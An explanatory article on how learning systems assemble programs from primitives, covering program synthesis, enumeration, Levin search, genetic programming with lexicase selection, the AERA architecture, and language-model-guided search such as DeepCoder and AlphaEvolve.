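# How learning systems build programs from simple parts, and why the results cannot be fully specified in advance

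## What does it mean for a learning system to build its own programs?

A learning system builds its own program when learning produces a procedure that no person wrote. In program synthesis, a person states what a program should do, and the system searches for a program that does it. According to Solar-Lezama's *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (2018), the first commercial application was FlashFill, a feature of Excel 2013. The user types a few examples of the output they want, and FlashFill derives a small program from them and runs it on the rest of the spreadsheet. Other systems evolve populations of programs, or use a large language model (a neural network trained to produce text, including code) to write them.

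In most machine learning, people fix the procedure beforehand, and training adjusts the numbers inside it rather than building a new one. Fitting a straight line to data, for example, sets the line's slope and height, but the result is a straight line whatever the data look like. A neural network has far more numbers to adjust, but its sequence of multiplications and additions usually stays the same throughout training. Solar-Lezama describes machine learning as searching a tightly prescribed class of functions, while program synthesis aims at general methods for wider classes, including programs with loops.

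### Tuning a procedure and assembling one

*Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (Sheneman, 2026) combined the two kinds of learning in one experiment on batteries. A rechargeable battery holds a little less charge after each cycle of use, and the loss can suddenly speed up, at a bend in the curve called a knee. The search began from Q = q₀ − B√k, a formula without a knee, where Q is the remaining capacity, k is the number of cycles, and q₀ and B are numbers to fit. Gradient descent, the standard fitting method, adjusts these numbers step by step to reduce the error. However long it runs, it can't produce a knee from this formula, because the curve is smooth for every value of q₀ and B.

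A language model rewrote the formula, and gradient descent fitted the numbers in each new version. The search tried 600 candidate programs in three separate populations. Two of the three arrived at min(q₀ − B₁√k, q₀ − B₂k), the smaller of two curves, which bends sharply where the curves cross. This has the same form as the formula Sheneman had used to generate the data. Forecast error on later cycles, which the fitting had not used, fell from 0.0301 to 0.0111.

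Real data are a harder test than data generated from a known formula. On 117 real battery cells, the program selected by the search only tied with the best hand-written model in one forecasting task, but beat it by a factor of 1.7 in a harder one. Tuning by gradient descent also mattered. When Sheneman kept the discovered structures but replaced gradient descent with a gradient-free method given the same computing time, the forecasts became 9 to 27 times worse.

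Structure and numbers are separate things to learn, and a program usually has both. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, a survey of methods that combine programs with neural networks, describes a system that learned a program for deciding from tracking data whether two laboratory mice are sniffing each other. Roughly, the program answers yes if the mice are close together, and if they aren't, it answers yes only when their accelerations are similar. The if-then arrangement is structure, while the distance that counts as close is a number. The program, which a biologist can read, was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for a neural network.

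Gradient descent changes numbers by small amounts, which doesn't work for a program's structure because structure changes in jumps. A formula either contains a "min" or it does not, so there is no halfway point for gradient descent to pass through. This is the main reason building programs needs its own methods.

### A small language for lists

Every learning system that builds its own programs starts with primitives, the basic operations that its designers give it. A program is any structure of operations that an interpreter, a fixed mechanism, can execute step by step. The interpreter treats each program as data. Sheneman, for example, built one interpreter and used it unchanged to run every candidate formula in turn.

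Five primitives that work on lists of numbers are enough to show most of what can happen.

| Primitive | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SORT | puts the numbers in ascending order | [4, 9, 2] becomes [2, 4, 9] |
| REVERSE | turns the list around | [4, 9, 2] becomes [2, 9, 4] |
| TAIL | drops the first item | [4, 9, 2] becomes [9, 2] |
| HEAD | returns the first item, as a number | [4, 9, 2] gives 4 |
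| REPEAT-UNTIL | checks a condition, and runs some operations again and again until it holds | repeating TAIL until one item remains turns [4, 9, 2] into [2] |

HEAD and TAIL need a list with at least one item. A program is a chain of primitives that the interpreter runs from left to right, passing each result to the next step.

The chain SORT REVERSE TAIL HEAD finds the second largest number in a list, which no single primitive in the table does. Given [4, 9, 2], SORT produces [2, 4, 9], REVERSE turns that into [9, 4, 2], TAIL drops the 9 and leaves [4, 2], and HEAD returns 4. The ability comes from the order of the steps. TAIL removes the largest number only because SORT and REVERSE have already moved it to the front.

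A domain-specific language is a small programming language whose primitives suit one kind of task. *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that learns to write short programs in such a language, designed for lists. Its primitives include HEAD, SORT and REVERSE, as well as functions that filter a list or do arithmetic on each item. One program in the paper keeps the negative numbers in a list, multiplies each by 4, sorts the results and reverses their order.

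The language is deliberately small. A full language such as C++ offers so many ways to continue a half-written program that search becomes very slow, and leaving out loops or most types of data reduces the possibilities. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation (2025)*, a review of the field, describes the restriction as a bias towards "reasonable" programs. In one branch, syntax-guided synthesis, users supply the restriction themselves by giving the system a grammar of the programs it may consider, along with a statement of what they want. The drawback is that the system cannot find a program outside the language, however long it searches.

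At the other end of the scale are Turing-complete languages, which can express every computation that any computer can perform, given enough time and memory. They are named after Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Shannon's 1953 article *Computers and Automata* explains Turing's further discovery that one such machine can do the work of all the others. If its tape holds a coded description of any other machine, this universal machine acts as an interpreter and computes the same number that machine would, normally more slowly. Python and nearly all other general-purpose languages are Turing-complete.

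The five list primitives are not Turing-complete. None of them lengthens a list or makes a new number, so a program that starts from [4, 9, 2] can produce at most 16 different lists, including the empty one. The language already has a loop, so a few more primitives for adding items to a list and changing its numbers would make it Turing-complete.

### Specifications and three ways to fail

To search for a program, a system needs a specification of what the program should do. The specification may be a logical formula, a set of tests or a score to maximise. Often it is a few examples, each pairing an input with the correct output.

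At least three programs satisfy the single example "[4, 9, 2] should give 4". SORT REVERSE TAIL HEAD finds the second largest number, SORT TAIL HEAD finds the second smallest, and HEAD returns the first, which here is also 4. Balog and colleagues call the choice between such programs the ranking problem, and they note that a popular answer is to take the shortest program that fits. Here that would be HEAD, which is useless for finding the second largest number. A second example, "[1, 5, 8, 3] should give 5", rules out both wrong programs, because HEAD gives 1 and SORT TAIL HEAD gives 3.

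More examples help, but they never cover every input, and on an input that nobody tried a program can fail in three ways.

A program that applies SORT, REVERSE, TAIL and HEAD in that order can crash. On the list [7], SORT and REVERSE change nothing, TAIL leaves an empty list, and HEAD then has no first item to return. Each step does what its definition requires, but the combination fails on some inputs.

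A program that a learning system builds can run forever. Suppose a search for a sorting program produces "repeat REVERSE until the list is in ascending order". This sorts [9, 4, 2] after one reversal. But [4, 9, 2] becomes [2, 9, 4], then [4, 9, 2] again, and the program keeps alternating between the two because neither is in ascending order. It gives no error message, so someone watching it can see only that it hasn't finished yet.

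A program can also finish normally with a wrong answer, as SORT TAIL HEAD does on [1, 5, 8, 3]. This failure is the hardest to notice because the program neither stops early nor stalls. Sometimes people would even disagree about whether the answer is wrong. SORT REVERSE TAIL HEAD returns 9 for the list [9, 9, 2]. If "second largest" means the second entry in the ranking, 9 is correct. If it means the largest number below the maximum, the answer should be 2. The two examples above don't show which meaning is intended, since neither contains a tie. Solar-Lezama calls this under-specification, and remarks that a good guess about what the user meant can decide whether a synthesis system is useful at all.

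### How fast the combinations grow

Suppose a language has 20 primitives and a program is a chain of 10. Each step has 20 choices, so there are 20¹⁰ possible programs, or about 10 trillion. In general, C primitives and chains of length T give Cᵀ programs, and Balog and colleagues assume search time grows at the same rate. Their code searched about 3 million programs a second. At that speed, searching all 10 trillion programs would take about 40 days, and searching all chains of 20 steps would take about a trillion years. Adding a step increases the total much more than adding a primitive. A twenty-first primitive would add about 60 percent to the ten-step total, while an eleventh step would multiply it by 20.

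These counts overstate the variety somewhat. REVERSE REVERSE leaves a list as it was, and HEAD SORT cannot run, since SORT needs a list and HEAD passes on a single number. But loops add variety that the counts miss, because a whole chain can sit inside a REPEAT-UNTIL, and that chain can contain another loop.

A designer can therefore describe everything the system might build in one line ("any chain of up to ten of these primitives") without knowing what most of those programs do. Reading every ten-step program at one per second would take more than 300,000 years. Reading them all would still not show everything they do, because a program's behaviour also depends on its input, and for Turing-complete languages no single procedure can tell in every case whether a program will finish (the halting problem).

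*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended, from the point of view of some observer, if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Having many possible products is not enough. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the T-th product after seeing the first t. Novelty means that for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with a higher expected error, so there is always a later product that is harder to predict. Learnability means that the expected error for a given T falls as the observer sees more of the earlier products, that is, as t grows.

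Static on a television screen fails this test. Each picture is different, but once the observer has learned that the pictures are random, there is nothing more to learn. A machine that printed random chains of list primitives would probably fail for the same reason. A huge space of possibilities does not guarantee lasting novelty either. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, but whose novelty began to level off after about a month. Combining parts makes open-endedness possible, but whether a system achieves it depends on how it searches and what it keeps.

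### Self-programming

People have wanted such systems for about as long as modern computers have existed. Solar-Lezama quotes Turing's 1945 remark that the machine itself could take over any part of writing instructions that became purely mechanical. Another writer, in the same journal issue as Shannon's article, complained that the learning programs of 1953 could learn only what their programmers had had in mind. This writer wanted a program that an operator could teach anything, even something the programmer had not thought of, and guessed that it would have to modify and extend itself as it learned.

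Richard Friedberg, a medical student at Harvard, tried something similar in the summer of 1957. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* reported that he used an IBM 704 to simulate a smaller computer, "Herman", together with a "teacher" and a "learner". The machine altered Herman's instructions at random and tracked the results. It succeeded at one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could think of, but only after several hundred thousand errors, according to *Some experiments in machine learning (1959)*. Joining two tasks of that size would multiply the time by several hundred thousand again, to perhaps a million hours of computing. This is the same explosion as in the list language. Friedberg was also not satisfied with how the success had come about.

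The term "self-programming" got a careful definition much later, after a workshop that the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM) organised at Google's headquarters in August 2011. IIIM's *Call for Papers* contrasted systems that follow predetermined programs with systems whose behaviour is, to some degree, "decided by the system itself". *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012), the editorial of a journal issue on the subject, gave a more exact definition. A system has a finite set of atomic actions, or primitives. Self-programming is the process that takes those actions and a goal, and produces a program, composed of the actions, that should satisfy the goal. The designers supply the principles for making programs, and the system settles the details while it runs, based on its experience.

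The definition excludes a learner that only changes parameters, because it does not compose anything from actions. It also excludes translating a complete high-level description into machine code, since the description already contains everything the program will do. Solar-Lezama similarly distinguishes compilers, which apply set rules in a set order, from synthesizers, which search for a program.

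The boundary between self-programming and changing parameters is unclear in places. Thórisson and colleagues count reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) as self-programming because a policy for choosing actions is a kind of program. Yet many reinforcement learners improve their policy by adjusting the weights of a neural network, which looks a lot like changing parameters. The question was also still open at the workshop. IIIM's *Summary of Workshop on Self-Programming* (2011) lists among its topics what distinction, if any, to make between self-programming and ordinary learning.

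Thórisson and colleagues also distinguish levels of self-programming. A level-one system builds programs, such as SORT REVERSE TAIL HEAD, only from the primitives it is given. A level-two system can also make new primitives. It might store SORT REVERSE under the name DESCENDING and then use that as a single step, which is the idea behind library learning. A level-three system can change the principles by which it makes programs, such as the order in which it tries combinations. Each added level makes a system more flexible, but also less stable and harder to analyse. There must be some level that the system does not rewrite. Thórisson and colleagues warn that a self-programming system without good principles to guide it may well do worse than an ordinary one, because it has more ways to go wrong.

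## How can a system find a working program among so many combinations?

A system can find programs without a neural network in several ways. With no principle to guide it, it can only try programs one after another. This method, called enumeration, works well for short programs if the system tries them in a sensible order and discards bad candidates early. Genetic programming starts with imperfect programs and improves them through repeated variation and selection. The AERA system builds procedures from small cause-and-effect rules that it forms while observing events.

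### Trying the shortest programs first

An enumerating search can combine SORT, REVERSE, TAIL and HEAD from the list language to fit the two earlier examples of finding the second largest number ([4, 9, 2] should give 4, and [1, 5, 8, 3] should give 5). It runs the 4 one-step chains on both examples, then the 16 two-step chains, the 64 three-step chains and the 256 four-step chains, for a total of 340. Only two of them, both four steps long, fit both examples. One is SORT REVERSE TAIL HEAD. The other, REVERSE TAIL TAIL HEAD, returns the third number from the end, which happens to be correct in both examples. Adding a third example, in which [7, 1, 3] should give 3, rules out this second chain because it returns 7.

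The search can rule out most of the 340 chains without running them. HEAD returns a number and every step needs a list as input, so nothing can follow HEAD. The answer has to be a number, which only HEAD returns, so every useful chain must end in HEAD. Checking types this way leaves 40 chains.

Comparing outputs cuts the number further. SORT SORT and REVERSE SORT produce the same ascending list as SORT, so whatever comes next will have the same effect after any of them. The search can build short pieces first, run each on the examples, and throw away any piece whose results all match those of an earlier one. Researchers call pieces with matching results observationally equivalent. With the three examples above, this leaves 21 of the 40 chains. The reduction grows with chain length, because every discarded piece would have started many longer chains.

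Programs that match on the examples can still differ on other inputs. TAIL TAIL SORT and TAIL TAIL REVERSE give identical results on all three lists, so the search keeps only one of them, even though they give different results on [1, 2, 3, 4]. The search still finds a program that fits the examples if a short enough one exists, but it may have dropped the one the user wanted.

A search can also try chains in order of probability instead of length. A designer who knows that most tasks involve sorting might give SORT a probability of 1/2 and the other three primitives 1/6 each. The probability of a chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps. SORT REVERSE TAIL HEAD then has a probability of 1 in 432, and REVERSE TAIL TAIL HEAD has a probability of 1 in 1,296, so the search would reach the right program first, even without the third example. Good probabilities are hard to know for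 a new task, and researchers later used neural networks to estimate them.

### Levin search

Testing candidate programs one after another can fail if they contain loops, because a program that never finishes keeps the search from reaching the next one. A step budget, which limits how many steps each program may run, works well only if the designer guesses a suitable limit. A small budget cuts off correct programs that are slow, and a large one wastes time on programs that will never finish.

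In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a method that avoids such a guess by dividing the running time among all programs. A program of l bits gets a share of 2⁻ˡ. Suppose the code for SORT is 00, for REVERSE 01, for TAIL 10 and for HEAD 11. HEAD alone has 2 bits and gets 1/4 of the time, while SORT REVERSE TAIL HEAD has 8 bits and gets 1/256. Every program ends at its first HEAD, so no program's code is the beginning of another's, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than 1.

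In practice, the search works in phases. In phase i, it restarts every program of at most i bits and runs each one for 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps, where l is the program's length in bits. A whole phase takes at most 2ⁱ steps, and each new phase doubles the time for every program.

If each primitive takes one step, SORT REVERSE TAIL HEAD needs 12 steps to process the three examples. Phase 8 allows it 1 step and phase 11 allows 8, which is too few. Phase 12 allows 16, so the search succeeds. All twelve phases together take fewer than 8,192 steps.

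The same reasoning gives the general bound. If a solution has l bits and takes t steps, including the time to check its answers, the search finds it in the first phase where 2ⁱ⁻ˡ is at least t. That phase takes fewer than 2 × 2ˡ × t steps, and all the earlier phases together also take fewer than that, so the total is below 4 × 2ˡ × t. A program that loops forever uses up only its own share of the steps. A program that is one bit longer is just as easy to find if it takes half as many steps.

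The factor 2ˡ makes long programs impractical to find. For a program of 100 bits, it is about 10³⁰. Theorists can still call Levin search optimal up to a constant factor, because 2ˡ doesn't depend on the size of the input.

The problem appears even in tasks that sound easy. *ReaComp* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a program is a chain of text replacements. Each step replaces a string of one to three characters with a string of zero to three characters. With a 26-letter alphabet, there are about 334 million possible steps, so testing every three-step program would take more than a billion years at a billion programs a second. *ReaComp* estimates that exhaustive search would take about 10¹⁷ years for the easier version of the benchmark and about 10¹⁹⁰ years for the harder one.

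The solvers in *ReaComp* avoid trying every combination by comparing each input with its output. They use the differences to guess which strings a program might need to replace, then extend only the most promising chains of replacements. This greatly reduces the search, but the shortcut is suited to text replacement. Searching for a program that finds the third number from the end of a list would require a different shortcut.

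### Genetic programming

Enumeration discards a program that gets 199 of 200 examples right, just as it discards one that gets them all wrong. Genetic programming uses the better program as a starting point for new ones.

The system starts with a population of random programs, often 1,000. It runs each one on the training examples, records its errors, and selects parents from those that did well. Altered copies of the parents form the next generation. The system repeats these steps until a program gets every training example right or the number of generations reaches a set limit.

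Crossover makes a child program from pieces of two parents. For example, SORT REVERSE HEAD finds the largest number in a list, and REVERSE TAIL HEAD finds the second-to-last number. Joining the first two steps of the first program to the last two of the second makes SORT REVERSE TAIL HEAD. Mutation changes a single parent at random. It could produce the same program by inserting TAIL before HEAD in SORT REVERSE HEAD.

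Many of the best results come from PushGP, which evolves programs in Push, a language where any sequence of instructions can run. *Effective Adaptive Mutation Rates for Program Synthesis* (Ni and Spector, 2024) describes PushGP's most successful kind of mutation. The system first inserts random instructions, typically one for every ten in the program, and then randomly deletes about one in eleven. A program of 100 instructions therefore grows to about 110 and shrinks back to about 100. Older methods replaced one instruction with another, so they could not add an instruction without removing one.

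Most mutations do damage. When Ni and Spector tried five mutation rates on six programming problems, the average mutation made programs worse at every rate. Choosing a rate by that average would mean choosing zero, and no program would ever improve. Progress depends instead on the best result among many children. When rates were compared by the best of 100 children, high rates worked better early in a run and low rates worked better later, when programs were already good and mutations could do more damage.

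This also explains why letting the mutation rate evolve along with the programs can go badly wrong. In Ni and Spector's runs, the evolved rates fell quickly towards very low values. On one problem, averaging a list of numbers, a fixed rate succeeded in 45 of 50 runs and evolved rates in only 16.

### Choosing parents with lexicase selection

Lexicase selection chooses parent programs by comparing their errors on one training example at a time. It puts the examples in random order and keeps only the programs with the lowest error on the first. Among those, it keeps only the best on the second, and so on until one program remains or the examples run out. If several programs are still tied, it picks one at random. It uses a new random order for each parent. The more obvious method, choosing programs with the lowest total error, favours programs that do fairly well on the whole task and loses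 those that do one part of it perfectly.

Here are four candidates for finding the second largest number, with the size of their errors on the three examples.

| Program | [4, 9, 2] → 4 | [1, 5, 8, 3] → 5 | [7, 1, 3] → 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT TAIL HEAD | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| TAIL HEAD | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| HEAD | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| SORT REVERSE HEAD | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Selection by total error always chooses SORT TAIL HEAD. Lexicase selection chooses it two times in three, but chooses TAIL HEAD whenever [1, 5, 8, 3] comes first, because only TAIL HEAD gets that example right. A program with poor overall results can therefore still produce children, which keeps the population more varied.

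SORT REVERSE HEAD and SORT TAIL HEAD are each one insertion away from the answer. SORT TAIL HEAD has the lowest total error, but SORT REVERSE HEAD never becomes a parent under lexicase selection. So the errors are only a rough guide to how close a program is to being right, and a search that follows them can discard a promising program.

Running every program on every example takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 programs, 200 examples and 300 generations, one run executes programs 60 million times. A common remedy is down-sampling, which uses a random subset of the examples in each generation. Using a quarter of the examples allows four times as many generations with the same number of program executions. But a random subset may leave out an important example for several generations in a row. *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (Boldi, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by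 checking which programs solve which examples. If the same programs solve two examples, the second adds little information, so the method tends to choose examples that different programs solve. This raised success rates significantly in both genetic programming systems tested.

### What genetic programming can and can't solve

Researchers usually test these systems on two collections of problems, PSB1 and PSB2. PSB1 appeared in 2015 with 29 problems from introductory programming texts (Helmuth and Spector, 2026, *The 2025 ACM GECCO Impact Award*). Each problem's specification is a set of input-output examples. A run succeeds only if it produces a program that is right on all the training examples and on a separate set of test examples. The success rate is the percentage of runs that succeed.

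*Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf, 2021) collected the results of 54 papers on PSB1. Of the 29 problems, 26 had been solved in at least one paper and three in none. Success rates varied greatly between problems.

| Problem | Task | Median success rate | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number IO | add two numbers | 96% | 100% |
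| Smallest | find the smallest of four numbers | 78% | 100% |
| Mirror Image | decide whether one list is the reverse of another | 71.5% | 100% |
| Vector Average | average a list of numbers | 32.5% | 100% |
| Checksum | compute a check character for a text | 0% | 56% |
| Collatz Numbers | count the terms of a number sequence | 0% | 0% |

These figures may be slightly too high, since some of the papers counted success on the training examples alone.

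The Smallest problem, which is to find the smallest of four inputs, is easy because evolution can solve it in stages. A program that returns the smaller of two inputs is already right on some examples. Comparing a third input makes it right on more, and comparing the fourth makes it right on all of them. Each addition lowers the error, so selection keeps it.

The Checksum problem has no such stages. A correct program turns each character into its numeric code, adds up the codes, takes the remainder after division by 64, adds 32, and turns the result back into a character. Sobania and colleagues traced a correct solution on a seven-letter word, which took twelve steps, and the output showed no sign of progress until the last one. A program that is correct except for the final conversion looks no better than a bad one, and its partial success can disappear in the next generation. They add that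 an experienced human programmer would probably not find the rule from examples either. Problems that need loops tend to be hard for the same reason, because an incomplete loop usually produces nothing useful.

Success also depends heavily on the primitives. On the Mirror Image problem, stack-based systems such as PushGP had a median success rate of nearly 100 percent, while systems that evolve programs from a grammar, mostly in Python, failed most of the time. Yet adding Python's function for reversing a list would make the problem simple. A high score can therefore be due to a convenient primitive as much as to a good search.

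*PSB2* (Helmuth and Kelly, 2021) introduced 25 harder problems from sources such as programming exercises and college courses. PushGP solved 13 of them with ordinary lexicase selection and 17 with down-sampling. A problem counts as solved if at least one run in a set, usually of 100, succeeds.

### Genetic programming beside language models

Researchers began comparing genetic programming with language models as soon as those models could write useful code. *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (2021) tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on a language model, on PSB1. Copilot solved 24 of the 29 problems, while stack-based and grammar-based genetic programming had each solved 25 across all published studies. The comparison was uneven because Copilot received a written description of each task, whereas genetic programming had to infer the task from examples.

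Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, ran PushGP 100 times on each PSB2 problem and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for a program 100 times. In one version GPT-4o received only the examples, as PushGP did, and in another it also received the written description. The middle row of this table comes from tallying their success rates for each problem.

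| | PushGP, examples only | GPT-4o, examples only | GPT-4o, examples and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once in 100 attempts | 17 | 15 | 18 |
| Problems solved in at least half of the attempts | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Solved at least once with 50 examples instead of 200 | 14 | 14 | 18 |

Given only examples, PushGP and GPT-4o performed about equally well overall, but they did well on different problems. On Fuel Cost, PushGP succeeded in 56 runs and GPT-4o in 2. On Spin Words, which requires reversing every word of five or more letters, PushGP never succeeded and GPT-4o succeeded in 52 runs. GPT-4o did much better when given a description of the problem, because the description made explicit what the examples only implied.

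Between them, PushGP and GPT-4o with descriptions solved 23 of the 25 problems. Only PushGP solved five of these, but on four of them it succeeded in at most 3 of 100 runs, which is weak evidence that it is especially good at such problems.

The effort was not equal either. A PushGP run could test about 1.2 million programs, while GPT-4o wrote one program per attempt and could not test it. But GPT-4o had cost far more to train, and it may have seen solutions to the many PSB2 problems that come from websites. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and language models have become much better at programming since. The comparison probably still shows how much the specification matters, since a short description can help more than hundreds of examples if someone can write one.

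### Building procedures from cause and effect

Enumeration and genetic programming both need a way to test whole programs many times, but a robot in a factory can't try a million programs to see what happens. AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture) instead adds one small rule at a time, based on what it has just observed, and combines the rules when it needs to act. It comes from the research group whose definition of self-programming appears in the previous section.

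*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) calls these rules models. Each model links an earlier event to a later one, for example "if a hand that holds an object moves, the object moves with it". A model can also contain a simple equation, such as new position = old position + distance moved.

The interpreter can use a model forwards to predict or backwards to plan. If the hand is at 3 and moves by 2, the interpreter predicts that the object will be at 5. If the hand is at 3 and the goal is to have the object at 5, it works backwards to find that the hand should move by 2. The hand must also be holding the object, so that becomes a goal too, and according to another model, the command "grab" achieves it. Models linked in this way form a chain from a goal back to commands the system can carry out. This chain is the program, which the system assembles at run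 time.

New models come from surprises. If a prediction fails, or a goal comes true that no model had predicted, AERA looks back over the events just before. It goes through these steps:

1. It removes the events that existing models already explain.
2. It pairs each remaining event with the surprising result, as a possible cause.
3. It replaces the particular values with variables, so that the model applies to other objects and places.
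4. It looks for a simple linear equation that connects the variables.
5. If a variable is still unexplained, it looks at an older event and tries to make that a precondition.

Many of these guesses are wrong, because one event can follow another without being caused by it. So each new model starts with a low reliability and has little influence at first. AERA counts how often each model's predictions come true and deletes models that do badly.

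Nivel and colleagues contrast this with the Gödel machine, a design by their co-author Jürgen Schmidhuber. A Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement, and the original design searches for proofs with Levin's method. Nobody had built a full one by 2013, and Nivel and colleagues thought the search would probably take too much computation. AERA judges changes by experience instead of proof. This makes learning computationally practical, but a misleading environment can fill the system with useless models.

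### Learning to conduct an interview

Nivel and colleagues tested an AERA system called S1 by having it watch two people talk in a simulated videoconference. Each person saw the other as an animated figure, with a table of objects between them. S1 received their words, the timing and pitch of their speech, and the movements of their heads and hands. It then took the place of one of them.

In the first experiment, an interviewer told an interviewee to pick up coloured cubes and spheres and put them somewhere else. S1 watched about 17 turns of conversation, which took two and a half minutes, and could then play either role. Among other things, it had learned to grab an object before moving it, to point while saying "there", and to use "it" for an object already mentioned.

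The second experiment was an interview about recycling, with a vocabulary of 100 words and no grammar supplied. S1 needed about 20 hours and 8,000 turns. Nivel and colleagues attribute the increase to the sentences, which can combine words in far more ways than the first task allowed. Building from observation therefore still takes longer as the number of possible combinations grows, although 20 hours is far less than an exhaustive search would take.

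Nivel and colleagues found no errors by S1 in the videos of either experiment. S1 also handled a new situation. It had seen the interviewer interrupt when time was running out at the end of an interview. When a person deliberately gave long answers to the early questions, S1 predicted that the interview would overrun, and interrupted.

The result is impressive for a system that nobody had programmed to conduct interviews, but the designers had built in quite a lot:

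- four commands: move hand, grab, release and point at
- models of what these commands do, including that grabbing links an object to the hand
- categories for what it observed, such as object type, colour, speech and the role of each person
- top-level goals, such as pleasing the interviewer, which meant getting a "thank you" or a new question
- in the recycling interview, a reward for speaking as the interviewee, or for getting the interviewee to speak as the interviewer
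- separate software for recognising speech and analysing its sound
- the learning procedure itself, with its list of possible equations

Nivel and colleagues call the starting knowledge a small seed. In an accompanying report, *Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture* (2013), they say that no system can learn efficiently from scratch in the real world, and that they write new starting code by hand for each domain. For an early prototype, this code is about 20 pages long, with sections on physics, speech, goals and control. S1 learned for itself how to combine these parts: the order of actions, what to say in reply, and when to say it.

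The test also favored S1, because the two people it watched were developers of the system, and it then talked to one of them in the recycling interview. Nivel and colleagues expect its skills to work with other people, but they did not test this. They also did not run another learning system on the same task, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from AERA's way of learning and how much from the seed.

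Some limits come from the method itself. S1 learned only from surprises, and it could connect only events it observed, which made hidden causes hard to discover. It also could not set up an experiment to find out something it didn't know.

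## What do neural networks add to the search for programs?

Enumeration and genetic programming usually start each new problem from scratch, even after solving many similar ones. A neural network can apply what it learned from earlier problems to new ones. It can guide an ordinary search towards likely programs, write whole programs for a computer to test, or carry out a program's steps itself.

### Guiding a search

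The network in DeepCoder, the 2016 system for list programs, receives five input-output examples and estimates how likely the program is to contain each of the language's 34 functions. It doesn't write any code. The examples often contain clues about which functions the program uses. If every output is a list of negative multiples of 4 in descending order, the program probably filters, multiplies by 4, sorts and reverses.

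Balog and colleagues trained the network on a large number of programs with matching examples, which they generated automatically. Their code enumerated short programs, dropped those with obvious flaws (such as having a shorter equivalent), and ran the rest on suitable inputs. The correct answers for training were the functions each program contained, which could be read directly from its text.

A method called "sort and add" then uses the estimates to decide which programs to try first. It starts by searching only the programs built from the most likely functions. If none of them fits the examples, it adds the next most likely function and searches again. Suppose the right program is a chain of five steps whose functions are all among the ten most likely. If the search starts with one function and adds one at a time, it tries at most 1⁵ + 2⁵ + … + 10⁵ chains, or about 221,000. There are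 about 45 million five-step chains of all 34 functions.

Balog and colleagues trained the network only on four-step programs, then tested the method on 100 five-step ones. For comparison, they ran the same search with the functions ranked by how common they are overall.

| Share of programs solved | Time limit needed without the network | Time limit needed with the network | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
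| 20% | 8,181 seconds | 9 seconds | 907 times |
| 40% | over 10,000 seconds | 264 seconds | more than 37 times |
| 60% | over 10,000 seconds | 4,640 seconds | more than 2 times |

The gain shrinks for harder programs, probably because a low estimate for even one needed function delays the whole search. Such a mistake only slows the search, which still reaches every function eventually and never accepts a program that fails the examples. Balog and colleagues also tried having a network write the whole program, but this did as well as the other methods only on programs of one or two steps.

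### Writing and testing whole programs

Language models made it practical to write whole programs, because they learn from huge amounts of code written by people. Their programs can look right and still be wrong, so many systems pair the model with an evaluator, which runs each program and scores it. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced one such system, FunSearch. Its successor AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, handles larger pieces of code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies it to code for computing on encrypted data, describes the loop:

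1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator.
2. The system picks programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. The language model writes a modified version.
4. The system compiles the new program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. If the program is correct and ranks high enough, it goes into the database, and the loop continues from step 2.

This is genetic programming with a language model in place of random mutation. Unlike random mutation, a language model can generate changes that a programmer might make. Sheneman's battery search, which discovered the bend in the curve, worked in much the same way. A database of only the highest scorers could soon fill with near-copies of one program, so AlphaEvolve keeps its programs varied. It can evolve separate populations, called islands, or keep the best programs of different lengths and complexities.

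FunSearch's best-known result is on the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with no three in a line. Each coordinate has three possible values, and lines may wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest set known before FunSearch had 496. FunSearch found one with 512. The language model wrote only a function that gives each point a priority. A fixed program went through the points from highest priority to lowest and added each one that did not complete a line. The problem suits this method because a computer can easily check whether a set is valid and count its points.

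Other groups have since built open versions of the loop. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems. The harder part may now be specifying what the program should achieve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

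### Choosing the next example

If the specification is a few examples, a language model may write several programs that fit them all. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) uses the disagreements between these programs to choose the next example. Its algorithm samples programs from a language model, gives each a probability, and groups those that behave alike on a sample of inputs. It then picks the input whose correct output should reduce the uncertainty most, and the user supplies that output. The algorithm removes every group that gives a different answer, and stops when one group has more than half of the remaining probability.

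In the previous section, the input [7, 1, 3] settled the choice between SORT REVERSE TAIL HEAD and REVERSE TAIL TAIL HEAD. The input [5, 8, 3] could not have settled it, because both chains return 5.

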